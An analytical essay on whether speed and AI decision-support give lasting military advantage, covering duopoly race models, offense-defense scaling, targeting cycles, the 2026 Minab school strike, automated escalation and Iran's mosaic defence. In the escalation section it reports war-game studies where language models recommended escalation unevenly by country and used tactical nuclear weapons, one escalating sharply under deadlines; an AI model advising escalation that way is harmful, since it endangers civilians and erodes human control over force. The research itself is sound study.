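Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap between two competing companies tends to widen or narrow. In their model, the gap depends on how much effort each company chooses to make and on chance. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction makes the two companies' combined payoff larger.

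A lead tends to grow when the leader has more at stake than its rival. Suppose the leader earns 10 and the rival nothing. If the rival caught up, the two would compete on price and earn 3 each. The leader would lose 7 and the rival would gain only 3, so the leader tries harder. Now suppose the leader earns only 6 and the two would earn 4 each if they were level. The leader would lose 2 and the rival would gain 4, so the rival tries harder.

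Budd and colleagues also identified effects from the cost of effort. For example, competitors can stop spending once a race ends, which can pull the race towards its end. In some of their simulations, however, the pattern of effort reinforced itself so strongly that the laggard worked harder even though every other effect favoured the leader.

If this reasoning carries over to war, domination may be hard to achieve because a country facing conquest usually has far more to lose than the conqueror has to gain. That should make the weaker side try harder, at least while it still has the means.

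Rasmusen (1989) argues the other way in *A Theory of Rivalry*, an unpublished draft he abandoned because so many similar papers were appearing. In his model the total prize is constant, and both sides try hardest when they are level. A follower that catches up gains a larger share of the prize but faces a harder fight. A leader that stays ahead keeps its share and avoids that fight, so it tries harder than the follower in every period except the last. Rasmusen suggested applying the idea to wars and arms races, but he warned that many influences are at work in such contests and that an answer for one particular model is useless by itself.

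Laggards can also gamble on a different line of research. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, assumed that both sides have the same fixed budget and choose only which line to follow. If both follow the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so the laggard has a reason to try another line, even a less promising one. Suppose the leader's line succeeds in 50 per cent of rounds and the laggard's in 45 per cent. The laggard gains a step on the leader in 22.5 per cent of rounds and loses one in 27.5 per cent. On average it falls further behind, but it has a chance of catching up, which it would not have if it copied the leader. Cabral's proof covers two competitors and two lines of research that are almost equally good. If one line is much better, both sides choose it.

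People seem to take more risks when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development that built up a risk to themselves. Falling behind drove participants towards the unsafe choice. The researchers had planned in advance to compare high and low levels of risk, but the data did not support a difference between the two.

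It may also be wrong to simply subtract erosion from feedback. *Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) models companies that gain know-how by producing and lose it over time. In the model, learning and forgetting together could lead to aggressive pricing and a dominant company, but learning alone could not.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

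Erosion is easier to observe in business than in war. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies ratings from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. These ratings are logarithmic, like x, so a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning a vote. Among 12 developers, those 10 points further behind the best rival in a skill improved by 4.8 points more with their next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 per cent.

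This looks like a contest in which erosion is stronger. But the 4.8 points can't be used as a value for c, because the leader usually also improves while the laggard catches up. The ratings cover only models that companies have submitted for public comparison, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the convergence.

The erosion of a lead can also weaken over time. According to *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), knowledge now spreads less readily from leading American companies to their competitors, which widens the technological gap between them. *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023) compares several possible causes of the changes in the American economy and concludes that this reduced spread of knowledge played the dominant role. A lead that used to settle at a modest size can grow much larger, even if the leader gets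 no faster, because competitors learn less from it.

### When the threshold moves

The simple model also assumes that the decisive threshold is fixed, so a 3 to 1 advantage has the same effect whether the smaller side has ten drones or ten million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens to an attacker's chances when both sides invest more, and argue that the threshold often shifts.

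One of their examples concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds a new one at random. The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If both sides spend five units, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has, on average, missed half of them, which leaves 2.5 zero days.

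| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker spends the same | Zero days if the attacker spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. An attacker with twice the defender's effort can expect five zero days when the defender puts in five units of effort, but none when the defender puts in ten. The value of a given lead therefore depends on how much effort both sides have put in.

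Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. In their example, an attacker can send at most one unit of force to each of ten points, and only the force beyond twice the defender's strength at a point gets through. If both sides have three units, the defender puts 0.3 at each point, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points, and 1.2 units get through in total. If the defender has five units, it can put half a unit at every point. Nothing then gets through however large the attacking army is, so no lead in numbers would be decisive.

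Missile defence is their main exception. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its missile, then on average five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 50 get through when a hundred face a hundred. A ship cannot fill the sky around it with interceptors because they would get in one another's way, so adding weapons on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

Automation works much like an increase in both sides' investment, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect tools that find software flaws to help attackers at first and defenders later. They add that these tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender sooner. But in the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the more a defender invests in AI, the more effective the attacker's extra investment becomes relative to the defender's, so an initial defensive advantage can shrink.

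Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, and it measures effort instead of speed. They suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they did not test this. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) deals with speed directly, by modelling attackers who must get past several layers of defence before someone detects them. A small change in the two sides' relative speed affects the chance of at least one breach as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Even so, attackers who could move quickly often choose to go slowly, because rapid activity sets off alarms.

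## What limits useful speed: slow steps, errors and escalation

In the simple model of a growing lead, being faster adds a fixed amount, s, to that lead every round. For an army that buys very fast software, s may be smaller than expected, because deciding is only one part of the cycle. Errors can reduce s further, and two very fast sides can get into a fight that neither wanted.

### The slowest step

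In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. His point applies to any process made up of steps. If one step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster.

Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes from the first sighting. The staff spend 60 of them deciding, and the aircraft spends 40 flying to the target. If software makes the deciding 100 times faster, that step takes 36 seconds. The flight still takes 40 minutes, so the whole cycle is only about 2.5 times faster.

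| Deciding becomes | Whole cycle | Whole cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 70 minutes | 1.4 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 46 minutes | 2.2 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 minutes | 2.5 times faster |
| instantaneous | 40 minutes | 2.5 times faster |

A rival with much worse software therefore loses very little. If Blue decides 100 times faster than before and Red only ten times faster, Blue's full cycle takes 40.6 minutes and Red's takes 46. Blue decides ten times as fast as Red but completes the cycle only 13 per cent faster. Halving its flight time would help Blue much more, cutting its cycle to 20.6 minutes.

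Decision speed matters more when the other steps are fast. If both sides keep armed drones circling nearby, so that the flight takes two minutes, Blue needs 2.6 minutes in total and Red needs 8, which makes Blue about three times as fast. Missile defence and cyber attacks are closer to this case than a bombing campaign is.

Amdahl's formula gives the time one strike takes. Commanders also care how many strikes they can make in a day, and a faster staff raises that number only until the force runs short of another resource.

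### Guns, aircraft and spreadsheets

The best-known American decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program and proposes targets and weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

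Maven's most famous success came at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, though the corps' first attempt to use it in 2020 achieved little. By 2022, 20 people there were doing targeting work that had needed 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These figures count staff, so they don't show that targeting became a hundred times faster.

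Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider how faster targeting affects resupply, since guns that fire more often run out of ammunition sooner. Planners have to forecast what the guns will need, find out what each unit has left, order more and work out how to deliver it. Maven already holds the planned targets, which helps with the forecast. But the units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, staff put the orders together by hand, and the delivery plan depends on which trucks are free and which roads are safe. If better targeting lets a battery fire 200 shells a day but trucks deliver only 120, the battery will soon use up its reserve and be limited to 120 a day.

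Air strikes take longer to plan. The US military prepares each day's flights over a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. Planners spend 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into objectives, 24 choosing and ranking targets, 30 matching targets with weapons, aircraft and refuelling tankers, and 6 writing the order. Some of this work overlaps, and the order goes out 12 hours before the flights begin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated in 2003 by having to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. A few aircraft stay on alert for such targets, but not enough to deal with dozens at once.

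Everything between the objectives and the finished order takes 48 of the 72 hours. If software did all of this instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours, so it could become at most three times faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a smaller gain. They think a program could produce a flight schedule in minutes, but that the scheduling step, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, would still take a few hours because people would have to review and revise the schedule.

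Scattered data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Parcel companies solve similar scheduling problems every day, but much of the data military planners need sits in spreadsheets and slides that belong to individual units. Secrecy rules and poor connections often force headquarters to keep separate copies, which then stop matching. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep using the old list and bomb the building.

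An army that fixes these problems will gain far more than one that only buys targeting software, which its rivals can buy too.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide what is worth hitting. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. This makes the other parts of a decision more valuable, including data and judgement about what matters and how much.

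Suppose a program estimates a 90 per cent chance that a building is military. If hitting a civilian building is as bad as hitting a military one is good, a strike makes sense whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. If the mistake is 20 times as bad, the commander should wait until the chance is above 95 per cent (20/21). The factor of 20 is a value judgment, so more satellite imagery can't determine it.

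Easier prediction also creates more of these choices. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but less than a minute and a half on each of 10,000. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

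Judgement about the war as a whole is scarce too. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

One reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that AI now does some of the judging. After a US missile hit an Iranian school, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the system can now re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use.

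Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that working out whether a building is a school is still prediction, and that deciding how much weight to give the children inside is judgement. This seems right, but a person can set that weight once and software can apply it to every target. Judgement would then take much less human time than their argument suggests. It would also matter more, because one badly chosen weight would affect thousands of strikes.

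### The school in Minab

The school was Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missile hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that more than 120 children were killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June President Trump said that "mistakes are made". In September the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe US forces had hit the school (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). It found that they had not done everything feasible to check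 that the building was a military target, and that the strike amounted to the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. US officials did not respond to its requests for information. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its own report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

There is much less dispute about the old data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reported in March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the strike relied on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of an adjacent Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed it as military. An analyst flagged the change in 2019. The people planning the strike never saw the note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange the information,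 according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation.

The role of AI is harder to establish. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that members of Congress asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the compound would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials in a New York Times story, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. But these accounts date from the first weeks,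 and in May *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) still called AI's part in the strike unclear.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. AI could have made the faulty intelligence more dangerous without producing it, because AI changes the conditions in which people check their information.

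This explanation puts the blame on speed more than on any particular program, and the evidence for it is mixed. The record was wrong for years before there was any time pressure. An analyst caught the mistake in 2019, but a slow bureaucracy lost the correction. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they did, they had time to check but saw nothing that gave them reason to doubt the record.

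Speed did affect how many more strikes the military made before it understood the mistake. Forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month, or more than 400 a day. The military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026). But evidence that old intelligence was to blame began to emerge only about a week later, according to a report carried by KEYT, an American television station. At the average rate, forces hit about 3,000 targets in that week. If the same fault had affected one record in a thousand, it would have caused about three more wrong strikes in that time. A campaign ten times slower would have made 300 strikes and probably none of those mistakes.

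Faster software might also have prevented the strike. A search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and Albergotti argues that AI would probably have noticed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images. This is plausible for this error, but it doesn't show that AI reduces errors overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Maven can also flag a stale record in the military's official databases, but people still have to correct it.

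### A strike decided in advance

Eight months before the Minab strike, the US military had attacked Iran very differently, in Operation Midnight Hammer. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew to Iran while others headed out over the Pacific as a decoy. Over about 25 minutes, the bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

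Burak Oktenli, a guest contributor to the British defence think tank RUSI, argues in *The Hour That Worked* that the operation went well because planners had made the difficult choices long before. Engineers had designed and tested the bomb for deeply buried targets. Planners had decided which weapon to use on each site, how many to drop and what intelligence to rely on. The crews were carrying out a plan, so they did not have to choose targets under pressure.

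Oktenli distinguishes this from pre-delegated authority, in which a commander on the spot has advance permission to use force within set rules. The crews over Fordow, by contrast, had little left to decide. But in both cases people deliberate before the fight, when they have time. Oktenli thinks Epic Fury did the opposite, because it left so little time for targeting that nobody had to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate.

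One objection to Oktenli's argument is that Midnight Hammer was an easier problem, with a few fixed sites that intelligence agencies had watched for years. He accepts this, but replies that the school wasn't hard to find either, and that no one was required to check. The other objection is that no army can script every operation. He agrees, and asks only that every operation, however fast, include a step where someone confirms the data, and that others can inspect that step afterwards.

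Albergotti's account complicates the comparison, because planners had probably chosen the Minab compound in advance too. Deciding early leaves more time to think, but the facts can change in the meantime. Midnight Hammer's planners kept watching their few sites, while the record for Minab went uncorrected for years. With only one operation of each kind, and the Pentagon's inquiry unpublished, nobody can say how much of the difference came from deciding early and how much from having so few targets.

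### When two automated sides meet

Minab involved one fast side and a building that could not react. If both sides use fast automated systems, each system responds to the other's actions, and a small incident can grow before anyone notices.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human orders. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines two of their features: they can act faster than people, and they leave people with less control. Both could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that expects to lose within minutes if the other side strikes first has a reason to strike first itself, even if it would rather not fight.

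Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, described a more accidental route to escalation in *Army of None* (2018). He called it a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no outside authority can halt both sides in a war. Neither side can test beforehand how its systems will interact with the other's, because rivals keep their software secret.

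Suppose Red's system answers every attack with one 1.2 times as strong. Blue's answers with one 0.9 times as strong, so Blue's designers believe it is cautious. After each exchange, meaning one response from each side, the attacks are 1.08 times as strong (1.2 × 0.9). If each response takes ten seconds, 30 exchanges fit into ten minutes, and the attacks become about ten times as strong. If each response takes an hour, the attacks are only about 1.5 times as strong after ten hours, and the two governments have had that time to talk.

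In this example the fight escalates because the two numbers multiply to more than 1. Slower systems would escalate too, but people would have much more time to stop them. If Red's number were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the fight would gradually die down, however fast the systems were. Blue cannot tell whether a fight will escalate by studying only its own system.

Experiments have tested parts of this argument, but few have tested speed directly. One exception is a war game at RAND, an American research organisation. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, had players command forces with many autonomous weapons in an East Asian crisis, and found that the speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation. War games help identify what might go wrong, but they provide little evidence of how often it would, since the result depends on the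 scenario and the players.

Later experiments used language models as decision-makers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about international politics. Some models recommended much more escalation than others, and most recommended it more readily to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. If governments relied on such models, none would know its opponent's equivalent of the 1.2 or 0.9, and that number might change with the model or the country it was advising.

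Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London went further in *AI Arms and Influence*, having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. The games were turn-based simulations, so they can't show what would happen in a real crisis or at machine speed. Still, the effect of the deadline is worrying, because the main purpose of faster weapons is to leave the other side less time.

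### Limits set in advance

Keeping a person in charge of every response would prevent most accidental escalation but lose most of the speed. A possible compromise is to have people deliberate beforehand and build their conclusions into the system as limits, which take almost no time to apply.

In the example of Red and Blue, Blue's designers could forbid their system to launch an attack more than three times as strong as the first one without a commander's approval. Blue's attacks would then stop growing at 3, and Red's, at 1.2 times Blue's, would level off at 3.6. A limit on one side is enough to stop this kind of escalation, but it would not stop a Red government that wanted a bigger war.

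A limit could have helped at Minab too. The military could require software to block any strike on a building whose record nobody has confirmed within, say, 30 days. A computer can check a date in a fraction of a second. Confirming thousands of records would still be slow, but analysts could do most of it before a war and concentrate on buildings that civilians might have moved into. Central Command has tightened its review of planned targets since the strike, which is a step in this direction.

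Allies would gain as well. RUSI's commentary explains that NATO members have long been able to play a "red card" and refuse to take part in a strike that breaks their national rules. They need time to look at the target and the intelligence behind it, and they don't have that time when a cycle lasts seconds. Oktenli therefore wants NATO's standards to require people to settle the authority to use force, and check the data behind it, before a system goes into action.

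These limits cover only what their designers thought of, and commanders who are losing will be tempted to loosen them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that even without a crisis, leaders may cut staff and time when software speeds up some steps, because they underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need.

An enemy can also exploit these limits. If it learns of Blue's ceiling, it can attack just hard enough to reach that ceiling, then press on while Blue waits for a commander's approval. It can also move its launchers often enough to keep Blue's records out of date if it learns of a rule requiring recent confirmation.

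## How a slower side can answer: Iran in 2002 and 2026

A side that can't match its opponent's speed can still make that speed less useful. The US military encountered several ways of doing this in a 2002 war game against an imaginary country much like Iran, and again in its real war with Iran in 2026.

### A war game in the Persian Gulf

The game, Millennium Challenge, cost $250 million and lasted three weeks. It involved 13,500 people, who fought partly with real units and partly in computer simulations, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). One of the ideas it tested was Rapid Decisive Operations. General W. F. Kernan, whose command ran the game, said its concepts would help commanders use their superior information to "make better decisions." His remark appears in the opposing commander's declassified report, the National Security Archive's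 *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2024).

That commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who led Red against an American Blue force. Blue was very good at intercepting electronic messages and expected to learn Red's plans that way once it had destroyed Red's command posts. But Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and its control towers signalled to taxiing aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*.

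If a courier needs two hours each way, a unit that asks headquarters a question waits four hours for the answer, while Blue's commanders get theirs in minutes. Van Riper avoided most of this delay by giving his units their goals in advance and letting them choose how to reach them, much as Boyd had recommended. He called this approach "In command and out of control" (quoted in Spoils of War's *The US Military Rigged a War Game*). The approach depended on commanders who had known one another for a long time and could guess what the others would do.

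Blue then issued an ultimatum that ended by demanding unconditional surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired cruise missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for Blue's ships. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and, in about ten minutes, sank sixteen warships: an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. A real attack with the same result would have killed about 20,000 Americans.

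The organisers put the ships back in the game and carried on, which was reasonable because thousands of people had come for three weeks of exercises and the first battle had ended almost at once. The new rules are harder to defend. They told Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could attack them, forbade it to shoot down incoming aircraft, and made it reveal where its units were. Van Riper stepped down and wrote that Blue had not been fighting "a thinking and adaptive enemy".

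Kernan insisted that the game was "free play", and a spokesman for his command said it had properly validated the main concepts, according to Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002*. But in its own review, the command acknowledged that it had restricted free play so that Blue would win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

The sixteen ships sunk in the game are poor evidence of what Iran could sink in reality, since the number depended on how the simulation treated the fleet's defences. Red was also not slow in every sense, because it attacked first. The game is better evidence of the limits of processing information quickly. Blue could process what it saw much faster than Red could, but this did not help when Red controlled most of what Blue could see.

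### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 struck just over 150 in its first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, written five months into the 2026 war. On the first night, an air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The attackers also killed the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that exists to protect the regime, and dozens of other commanders. US forces soon had air supremacy, which let them strike almost anywhere in Iran at little risk.

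The American campaign lasted 39 days, until 8 April, and included more than 13,000 strikes, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). In that time Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members.

US Air Force doctrine explains why the first day mattered so much. Hitting many kinds of target at once is supposed to leave the enemy unable to understand what is happening, let alone adapt. The Just Security assessment accepts that the opening strikes had this effect and took place inside Iran's OODA loop. But no other force was ready to exploit the confusion, so the benefit "rapidly decayed". In 2003, by contrast, early strikes on Iraq's leaders helped the coalition attack the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops,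 while a ground army was already invading.

The pace of strikes also dropped. Air forces run short of bombs and crews need rest, and an average day of the campaign had less than half as many strikes as the first day. By August the United States was attacking in bursts, and each pause between them gave Iran time to recover.

### Thirty-one commands

Iran's forces kept fighting without their leaders partly because they had prepared for it. Iran calls this approach mosaic defence, and it divides the IRGC into 31 provincial commands. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) traces it to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq's highly centralised army collapsed within about 26 days. Iranian planners concluded that an enemy could beat an army with one centre by destroying that centre. General Mohammad Ali Jafari oversaw the new doctrine in 2005, and the IRGC began to reorganise a few years later.

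Each command has its own intelligence staff, supplies, missiles and drones, and can call up local members of the Basij, a volunteer militia. If it loses contact with Tehran, it already has authority to fire under earlier instructions. Every senior post has several replacements named in advance. After Khamenei died, an interim leadership held power until his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

Simple arithmetic suggests why an army divided into independent commands is hard to defeat with an opening strike. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of putting any one headquarters out of action. If the army has a single headquarters, that is also the chance of paralysing the whole force. If it has 31 independent commands, the chance of paralysing all of them is 0.9<sup>31</sup>, or about 4 per cent, and on average three survive. This calculation overstates the protection, because the real commands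 share factories and suppliers and so are not fully independent.

The mosaic defence doctrine had been in place for years before 2026, yet Iran did badly in June 2025, when Israel killed many of its senior commanders in the first 48 hours of a 12-day war. Iran's salvos became smaller and less coordinated. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) attributes the change in 2026 partly to lessons from that defeat and partly to the warning Iran had from an easily visible American build-up. If so, Iran adapted quickly between wars even though it was slow within them, and its doctrine worked much better after it had been tested in combat.

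Iran fired more missiles in the 2026 war than in the 2025 one. It launched between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles in June 2025, or about 31 to 46 a day. In 2026 it averaged about 56 missiles a day for more than three times as long. The comparison is not exact. The later figure may include other kinds of missile, and many of Iran's targets in 2026 were just across the Gulf, within range of weapons that could not reach Israel.

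Decentralisation had drawbacks. Mohan reports that Iran's coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic launches as the war went on. Some weapons hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, and others reportedly reached Turkey. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, attributed the Oman strikes to units that the government could not reach directly. Units that carry on without orders are also hard to stop, which is a serious problem for a government that wants a ceasefire.

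### Drones, interceptors and tankers

Iran attacked its opponents' supplies as well as their forces. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) puts the cost of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. At $50,000 each, all 4,400 drones would have cost Iran $220 million, the price of about 55 interceptors.

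The exchange was less bad for the defenders than the ratio suggests. They did not have to fire a Patriot at every drone, and an interceptor that saves an expensive radar is worth its price. Replacing the interceptors was the harder constraint. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, write that Iran's salvos used them up faster than anyone could make new ones. The US was also short of attack missiles. By late April, its forces had fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, while factories could make only a few hundred a year.

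Iran's most effective answer was to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states export most of their oil. Before the war, more than 100 ships a day passed through it. In mid-June, between two and five a day did, according to The Week's *Distrust lingers despite US-Iran peace deal framework* (2026). American and Israeli forces had already destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy, but Iran could still threaten tankers with mines, drones, small boats and shore-based missiles.

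This kind of threat can still work after heavy losses. Suppose a tanker's owner earns $2 million from a voyage and loses $200 million if Iran hits the ship. The voyage is worth the risk only if the chance of a hit is below 1 per cent. If Iran can hit one ship in 20 and air strikes destroy 60 per cent of its weapons, the chance falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and the owner still keeps the ship in port. The strikes have to destroy more than 80 per cent of the weapons, and prevent Iran from repairing or replacing them, before traffic returns.

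Escorting the tankers might have reduced the risk, but the United States needed help from its partners. President Trump's escort plan, Project Freedom, collapsed within days because Saudi Arabia refused to let American forces use its bases or airspace, even after Trump intervened personally. Shuker and Milburn report that the Saudis lacked confidence in American strategy. Iranian attacks had also shown them the dangers of helping the United States.

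### No settlement

The United States responded to the closure in April by starting a naval blockade of Iranian ports. On 17 June Trump signed an interim deal in which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would let it sell oil freely, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported. The deal soon broke down over who controlled the strait, according to CNA's *Hormuz Strait to remain shut until US meets interim deal conditions* (2026), and the United States restored the blockade on 14 July.

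Months of talks have not produced another deal. In September the two sides discussed reopening the strait and lifting the blockade in stages, but neither wanted to give up its leverage first, according to sources cited in MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). On 1 December Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement. Three days later, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met Iran's demands, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026).

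Each side can still hurt the other. Iran attacked ships 35 times in October, a record, and 21 times in November. Its annual inflation reached nearly 89 per cent in October, and a dollar now costs more than three million rials. These figures come from the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf oil exports* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, which also quotes Iran calling the situation "no war, no peace".

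### Four countermeasures

Red in 2002 and Iran in 2026 used four kinds of countermeasure. Each affects the faster side's decision cycle differently and has a drawback for the side that uses it.

| Countermeasure | Effect on the faster side's decision cycle | Example | Cost to the slower side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the central target | Strikes succeed but do not paralyse the enemy | 31 commands with pre-delegated authority | The government loses control of its units |
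| Hiding or faking what the enemy observes | Decisions rest on missing or false information | Couriers, underground missile stores, launches from commercial ships | Slow messages, and weapons that are harder to use |
| Absorbing losses | Each completed cycle gains less | Replacement leaders, cheap drones | Heavy damage and shrinking stocks |
| Moving the contest to slower ground | Quick decisions no longer settle the outcome | Closing the strait | Economic retaliation |

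In the simple model of a growing lead, removing the central target raises the decisive threshold. The attacker may be as far ahead as before, but it needs a much larger lead to end the war. A faster decision cycle helps little, because the difficulty is the number of targets the attacker has to destroy, not the time it takes to pick them.

Hiding disrupts the first steps of the decision cycle. A side that decides in one minute will still make the wrong move if its information is false. Iran stores missiles in underground "missile cities" and relies heavily on camouflage and deception. It also attacked systems that help its opponents see and coordinate, including radars and communications.

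But speed is valuable against an enemy that has to come out of hiding. Suppose a launcher spends ten minutes on the surface to fire. An attacker that needs 15 minutes to find and strike it always arrives too late, while one that needs eight can destroy it. Cutting that time from 15 minutes to eight would matter far more than cutting it from 60 to 30. This may be one reason Iran lost so many launchers, although its enemies also trapped some underground by bombing the entrances.

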